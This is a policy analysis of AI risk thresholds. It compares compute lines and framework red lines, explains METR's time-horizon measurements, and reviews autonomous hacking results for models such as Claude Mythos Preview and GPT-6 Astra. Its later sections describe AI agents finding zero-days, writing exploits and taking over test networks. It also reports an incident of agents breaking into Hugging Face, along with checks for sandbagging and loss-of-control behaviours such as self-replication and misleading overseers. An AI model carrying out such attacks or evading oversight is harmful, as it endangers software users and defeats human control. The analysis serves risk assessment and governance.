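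How soon frontier capabilities become generally available depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI models, estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, the low end of the range in the Singapore document. These estimates compare released models, so the lag behind laboratories' unreleased systems is longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. That is the gap between rival developers, and the Chinese company might not publish its weights.

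A government that responds to a frontier threshold may therefore have only months to repair software or strengthen biological defences, and theft would remove even that delay. Existing frameworks do little to extend it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that these frameworks set out what developers must do as their own models improve but contain little about who may obtain the same ability elsewhere. A company can restrict access to its best model but cannot stop a competitor from publishing an equivalent one.

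### Compute lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but President Trump rescinded the order. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, South Korea treats roughly the same number as a reference point, alongside capability and social impact, and China's standards committee TC260 has a tier for advanced systems near that number.

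Thresholds based on training compute appeal to treaty designers because inspectors can look for the chips that large training runs need. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They set the numbers low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. The ban would have prohibited DeepSeek's R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

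In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, weakened the case for the higher threshold. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's count includes post-training, so it doesn't leave out a large stage of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that, since Kaplan said only "most", Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

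Other developers use far more compute. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's estimates, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ would clearly cover that model but not most of the year's Claude models. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds a threshold, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading systems.

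Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute had left the Hugging Face affair, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic had already moved away from that threshold and has recommended 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers. That gives its recommendation some credence, though Anthropic also gains from being known as efficient.

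Moving the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would only delay the problem. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a rate Anthropic's policy uses as an illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Meanwhile, the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate a typical training run goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months. A fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models while dangerous abilities became possible below it.

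Regulators can still use compute to decide whom to question if they lower the threshold regularly and can also examine smaller models that perform unusually well. A treaty is harder to adjust in this way, and better algorithms make it harder to verify, as Katzke and Futerman concede. This is backslashN's main worry about agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters.

*The Essential Convergence*, a July 2026 report by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes a common threshold band for all the major powers. As GCSP describes it, the band would cover systems that both took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to train and show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. It would apply only to cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that escape control, and governments would review it as algorithms improve.

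The narrow scope is sensible, since states are more likely to accept limits on four extreme dangers than on AI in general. The numbers are badly outdated after five months. If a system has to meet both conditions, most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside the band. "Well beyond the previous state of the art" is also a baseline that rises as models improve, so a developer can stay under it by improving in small steps. The proposal would work better if a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities fell within the band regardless of the resources used to train it.

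### What the published lines cover

Developers, Chinese institutions and international groups have set capability thresholds for different purposes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level and a Critical level for each danger it tracks. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It uses yellow lines, which call for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red lines, which call for suspending development or release.

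The Cyberspace Administration of China released an expanded edition of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how the framework's passage on loss of control developed. Western and Chinese scientists proposed red lines in March 2024 through their meeting series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal from September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and gives examples.

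| Source | Cyber | Biological | Loss of control | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (July 2026) | No separate threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic weapons; a higher level covers replacing the scarce experts needed for novel ones | Has wide access, heavy reliance on it and enough autonomy and stealth for sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress |
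| **OpenAI** (April 2025) | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without human help | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without people | No tracked threshold; autonomous replication and undermining safeguards are research categories | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research |
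| **Google DeepMind** (September 2025) | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Gives actors with low or medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | Exploratory: reasons and hides well enough that it might undermine human control | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates any Google team that improves AI |
| **Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia** (July 2025) | Yellow and red lines for cyber offence | Yellow and red lines for biological and chemical risks | Yellow and red lines for deception, self-replication and collusion between AIs | Yellow and red lines for uncontrolled autonomous AI research |
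| **China's framework** (September 2025) | Automated attacks listed as a risk, with no level | Extremists gaining weapons knowledge listed as a risk, with no level | A sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power | No separate entry |
| **IDAIS** (March 2024) | Able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Substantially increases the ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Copies itself without approval, unduly gains power, or consistently misleads its overseers | Improves itself, or creates equally able systems, without human approval and help |
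| **Global Call** (September 2025) | Uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction | Systems that people cannot shut down at once, or that can copy themselves without authorisation | Systems that can significantly improve themselves without authorisation |

Biological thresholds are the most alike, at least among the American developers. Cyber thresholds vary much more. OpenAI has two detailed levels, while Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold, although its sabotage thresholds could still involve a cyberattack.

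Companies can also change what they will do when a model reaches a threshold while leaving the threshold's wording almost intact. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that soon will has contained the risk. This commitment resembles the assurance game between states.

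OpenAI's framework left the company's response at the Critical level largely unspecified, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The company had to improvise in August 2026, when it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and began preparing another version of the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

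Precise wording also causes difficulties. Anthropic defines a doubled pace of AI progress as two years of progress in one year. If a usual year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (nine times nine). In July 2026 the company clarified that AI tools could be speeding up research dramatically without the model crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles kept overall progress steady. It acknowledged that the start of runaway self-improvement had proved hard to define.

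### Harm to rivals and similar wording

Few of these thresholds concern relations between states. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest exception among the companies' thresholds, because it covers fields where fast progress could bring "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". That is mainly a threat that rivals pose to each other. The same policy recommends protecting the weights of such models from theft by even the most capable states, but adds that developers bound by a credible common safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to those weights.

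The IDAIS red lines come closest to describing a common threat. Scientists from both sides wrote them, and they apply to every AI system, including a government's own. The passage on loss of control in China's framework is similarly broad. The Straits Times cites an expert interpretation on the Chinese regulator's website that refers to risks to human survival and development. Chinese officials also describe AI as a threat from the other side. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

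A threshold can identify a common threat even if it wasn't written with rival states in mind. An engineered disease, for example, would spread across borders no matter which country's model helped make it. Cyber thresholds are more ambiguous, because a state might want its own AI agents to cross them while insisting that everyone else's stay below.

National approaches are similar enough that a Chinese and an American official would recognise the same short list of dangers, which makes a negotiation easier to start. GCSP takes this resemblance as a sign that the powers are beginning to agree, but similar wording can also come from researchers borrowing from each other's work, without either government having accepted a limit. The company frameworks are largely voluntary, the Chinese framework is guidance, and neither the IDAIS statement nor the Global Call binds a state.

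Words such as "significantly", "unduly" and "severe" can also be interpreted in many ways. An American and a Chinese laboratory could test the same model against the same wording and honestly reach opposite answers. Two governments trying to hold each other back would then face an uncertain threshold, the condition under which cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The experts in Schuett's survey most wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify (1.56), but none of the seven texts gives a foreign government the right to check.

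Biological weapons would be the easiest area in which to turn similar wording into a shared threshold, because the three companies already describe who a model would have to help and the scale of harm. China's framework names the danger but sets no threshold, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on how much help is too much, which tests would measure it, and what a developer must do when its model reaches that level.

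## Planning and writing code over long tasks

Many of the worst cases covered by the separate thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control require an AI to carry out a long project without human correction. An AI would need this ability to break into a well-defended network by itself, or to keep copies of itself running on other people's computers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives autonomous weapons development and self-replication outside human control as reasons to measure it. The ability matters less when a person does the planning. Someone who asks a model for advice on a pathogen can be dangerous even if the model can't work independently for more than an hour.

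Long-task ability is also most of what customers pay for. One task in that paper is to speed up a program for testing stock-trading strategies by a factor of 30, which takes a skilled programmer about eight hours. Neither Washington nor Beijing has any reason to fear an AI that can do this, so long-task ability alone does not meet the condition that the expected harm must exceed the advantage.

### How METR measures a long task

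METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, maintains the best-known measure of long-task ability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The model itself usually takes less time, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

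METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. The original 170 tasks ranged from picking out a certain type of file, which takes three seconds, to projects that take many hours.

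Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program scores the results. METR also checks for runs in which the agent cheated or ran out of computing budget. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability and zero into 50%, so a task of length h has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the probability of success is 80%.

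With natural logarithms, the formula is equivalent to saying that the odds of success are h/t raised to the power β. Take an invented agent with a horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.86:

| Chance of success | Task length |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 130 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 98% | about 6.5 minutes |

For a model's chance of success to rise from 50% to 80%, its odds have to rise from 1:1 to 4:1. Halving the length of the task multiplies the odds by only about 1.8, so the task has to be about a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

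Accumulating mistakes explain part of this gap. If the agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be 3.2 hours. Its actual success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

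The extremes of the curve are much less reliable than the middle. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. Because one curve has to fit every task, a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon.

### From two seconds to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. By early 2025, the company's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of frontier models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

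METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks and showed faster recent growth. The time horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
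| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | wide, and beyond the reliable range |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In May, it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

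Forecasters at METR have underestimated the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, she already thought this was too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's new results in November showed models such as GPT-6 Astra finishing tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

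At that rate, the time horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a month of work (167 hours) in a little over seven months. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, this would take only about 14 months. In 2025, Kwa and his co-authors expected the horizon to reach one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

It is less clear whether growth will stay this fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve fit METR's data and other measures. Two separate straight lines fit best, a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and a shallower one for earlier models. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine the growth rate. The speed-up appeared in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

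### Running out of long tasks

METR can only measure a model's limit if its tests include enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours, the estimate before the March correction, to eight or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

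The obvious remedy, adding longer tasks, is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would also have to pay for failed attempts. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do such a task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

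METR's main reply to complaints about noise is that the trend is more trustworthy than any one point on it. A set of tasks that happens to be too easy raises every model's horizon, so the rate of growth changes little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. However, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could still distort the trend.

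### Disputes over the curve

*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method nearly builds in the steady upward line. Under the logistic formula, solving one more long task raises a new model's time horizon by about the amount expected from the trend, and METR mostly adds models that it thinks will push the frontier. This may explain why individual models land near the line, but not why they arrive so quickly, since developers could have taken three years to solve the next task instead of three months.

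METR replies that an exponential trend fit the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It has seen no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. Kwa and his co-authors also found exponential growth when they applied the method to a separate benchmark of real software repairs, with a shorter doubling time of about 70 days.

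Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more serious problem. The standard formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. When Fithian let the data determine the relationship, two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off between a week and a month. If it does, a model could reach both horizons almost at once. Kwa agrees that a more flexible curve would be better, but METR had too few tasks to fit one when he wrote.

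### Tidy tests and untidy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results a program can score, while most jobs involve other people, half-stated goals and years of background knowledge. METR acknowledges this and compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors. On some repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times.

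Kwa and his co-authors also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR has since reported in its *Notes* that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automated tests.

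Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger than this. Naam compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured those models, so Naam converted their scores on another index into horizons, which may account for some of the difference. But a test by Epoch AI, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, points the same way. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

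These results are better evidence about models' effect on jobs than about the danger they pose. Criminals do not need code that colleagues can maintain, and they can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Attacking a well-defended target is messy in other ways, because its owners respond during the attack. The judgment that models still lack probably matters most for running a research programme.

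### A week or a month as a threshold

None of the frameworks compared earlier defines a threshold as a time horizon, but a week or a month of expert work would be a natural choice. Anthropic has come close to testing a one-week threshold. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to rely on, because a model that could do only a quarter of such tasks would still complete at least two of the three about 16% of the time.

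A horizon has some advantages as a threshold. Officials who know nothing about machine learning can understand a week of work more easily than 10²⁶ operations. A horizon measures how well a model performs, so better algorithms do not undermine it as they do a compute threshold. It could also give warning of dangers that nobody has listed. Models that did well on one of METR's tasks tended to do well on others, which suggests that the horizon reflects a fairly general ability, at least within software.

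The most immediate difficulty is measurement. Even a threshold as precise as 40 hours falls inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, so it would be unclear whether that model had crossed it. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equivalent to about 13 months of progress at the latest growth rate. A month-long threshold would be even harder to measure against, because most projects that take people months involve collaboration, and Kwa points out that nobody has settled how much help an AI should get in a test of that length.

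The relevant time horizon also depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred targets may be satisfied with a 10% success rate, which the invented agent above would manage on tasks of about 130 hours. An AI trying to hide from its operators might be caught after one mistake, so its 98% horizon of a few minutes would matter more. Neither figure is much use for predicting performance in a laboratory. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

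A threshold based on time horizon can also miss attacks that use many agents at once. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many agents can share the work. This makes sense for measuring planning, but a state or criminal group could run thousands of agents with modest time horizons against thousands of poorly protected systems, and none of those agents would reach a one-month threshold.

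For other dangers, a threshold set at month-long tasks may come too late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has already estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI's help.

Political resistance would probably defeat a cap in any case. If GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work, banning systems that can do that much would force companies to withdraw products they already sell, and setting the limit at a month's work would block next year's products. Most of the work that a general limit on long tasks would forbid is also valuable and harmless, so the limit resembles the low-risk case of the earlier game, in which both states cross.

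A time horizon is more useful for deciding which models need closer examination. A developer whose model reached a one-week horizon could be required to test its ability to hack, help with weapons, evade control and do AI research, and to let outsiders check the results. METR already treats measured ability as only one piece of evidence. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how it assessed whether GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR also had an AI review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and asked OpenAI for written assurances. Washington and Beijing could each accept such an examination without giving up the model if they trusted the examiner.

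## Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

Hacking has the most public test results of the abilities such an examination would cover. The United States and China were also hacking each other long before AI could help.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an outsider can abuse, and an exploit is code or data that does so. Specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day while the software's developers don't know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. A patch is a correction to the program. It protects only the people who install it, and publishing it also gives attackers a clue to what was wrong with the old version.

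American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software. Linux, a free operating system, runs most of the world's servers. China has spent years replacing foreign products in government offices, but two of its best-known domestic systems, Kylin and openEuler, are built on Linux. Programmers also build new software from shared components. The encryption library wolfSSL is in billions of devices, and nearly every major video service relies on a package called FFmpeg. A mistake in such a component can expose both an American bank and a Chinese ministry.

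### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company tested it. Testers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a security flaw and let it work alone. Another copy of the model judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Human specialists checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

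Unknown flaws make a good test because a model cannot have memorised them from its training data. Mythos Preview found some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

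The model improved even more at writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could find flaws but seldom exploit them. It found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, since fixed, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure a model could cause on a scale from one (a simple crash) to five (full control of the program). Two older models each reached level three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs. It still failed in some cases, such as when it found a flaw in software that separates cloud customers from one another but could not produce a working exploit.

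Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so any developer that builds a sufficiently good AI programmer should expect it to have the same skill. Using the model this way also took little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

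Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners that build or maintain important software early access to the model. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that together they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed about 91% as real flaws and 62% as high or critical.

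In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move", finds the data strange and objects that Anthropic wants outsiders to trust figures they cannot check. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but its figures do have problems. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the company's public ledger about five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a program's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

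If 91% of the 6,202 findings are real and the maintainers' ratings are typical, a little over 3,000 are serious. Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 is therefore somewhat inflated, but even 3,000 serious flaws is a very large number.

### Independent tests and newer models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models mainly with capture-the-flag problems, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, and cyber ranges, in which it has to work its way through a simulated computer network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20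 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had expected competitors to need six to 18 months to catch up. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same range in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview had finished it in three of ten, but that difference is too small to separate the models after so few attempts. Their scores on the expert problems are also within the margin of error, at 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview in a comparison reported by The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics cited this near-tie as a reason for calm. The near-tie does weaken the idea that Mythos was unique, but the ability is harder to contain now that two companies have it.

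In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No one defended either range, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had been given access.

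The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke through in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%.

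Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It adds that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a customer could do to a real company with the public version, but much better evidence about what a state could do with its own copy or a thief with a stolen one.

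The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later exceeded that trend.

At this pace of improvement, the best models soon score so close to the maximum on a benchmark that it can no longer show which is better or how much they have improved. The Decoder reported in May that AISI's test environment had reached that point. The security company Irregular has one of the few test suites on which the best models still score well below the maximum. It uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63% of easy tasks, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The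 difficulty labels are clearly imperfect, since the model did better on hard tasks than on medium ones.

| Test | What a model has to do | Notable result | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybench** | Solve capture-the-flag problems | 100% (Mythos Preview) | Yes |
| **ExploitBench** | Develop exploits | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| **The Last Ones** | Take over a weakly defended company network | 6 of 10 attempts (Mythos Preview, May) | Little use for comparing the newest models |
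| **Zero Energy** | Take over a better-secured network | 12 of 12 attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Yes, for the strongest models |
| **FrontierCyber** | Meet security goals on real software and hardware | 39% of hard tasks, no elite ones (GPT-6 Astra) | No |

### Shared flaws, cheap searches and slow repairs

The argument that AI's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities is a common threat has five premises: both countries depend on the same flawed software, AI makes the flaws cheap to find, developers patch them more slowly than others discover them, small groups get the same tools as governments, and those groups' attacks do damage across borders. If all five are true, neither government can protect itself just by having better hackers than its rival.

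There is strong evidence that rival powers share software flaws, but whoever finds a shared flaw first can also exploit it. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, which may let state hackers learn of them early. Either government can try to protect its own most sensitive machines while leaving its rival's exposed.

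Searching is also cheap, at least for whoever has a strong model. If the "several dozen" findings in the OpenBSD search came to about 40, each cost roughly $500 before anyone checked it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that when answers are easy to check, a state can tolerate an enormous number of cheap failed attempts for a single success. The paper adds that the United States cannot control which models other nations release.

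Defenders can run cheap searches too, but they have to fix nearly everything. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, an attacker finds 100 of them, and the maintainers have already fixed 90% of the total. If the two searches are independent, about ten of the attacker's flaws still work, and one may be enough. Even if the maintainers have fixed 99%, about one still works. Defenders do better if they search first and both sides use similar models that find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that such overlap occurs.

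Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported. Many of those reports were recent, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days, but some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Garrity's figures from about three months later show 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings of all severities, or 0.8%. That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the flaws. They had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn.

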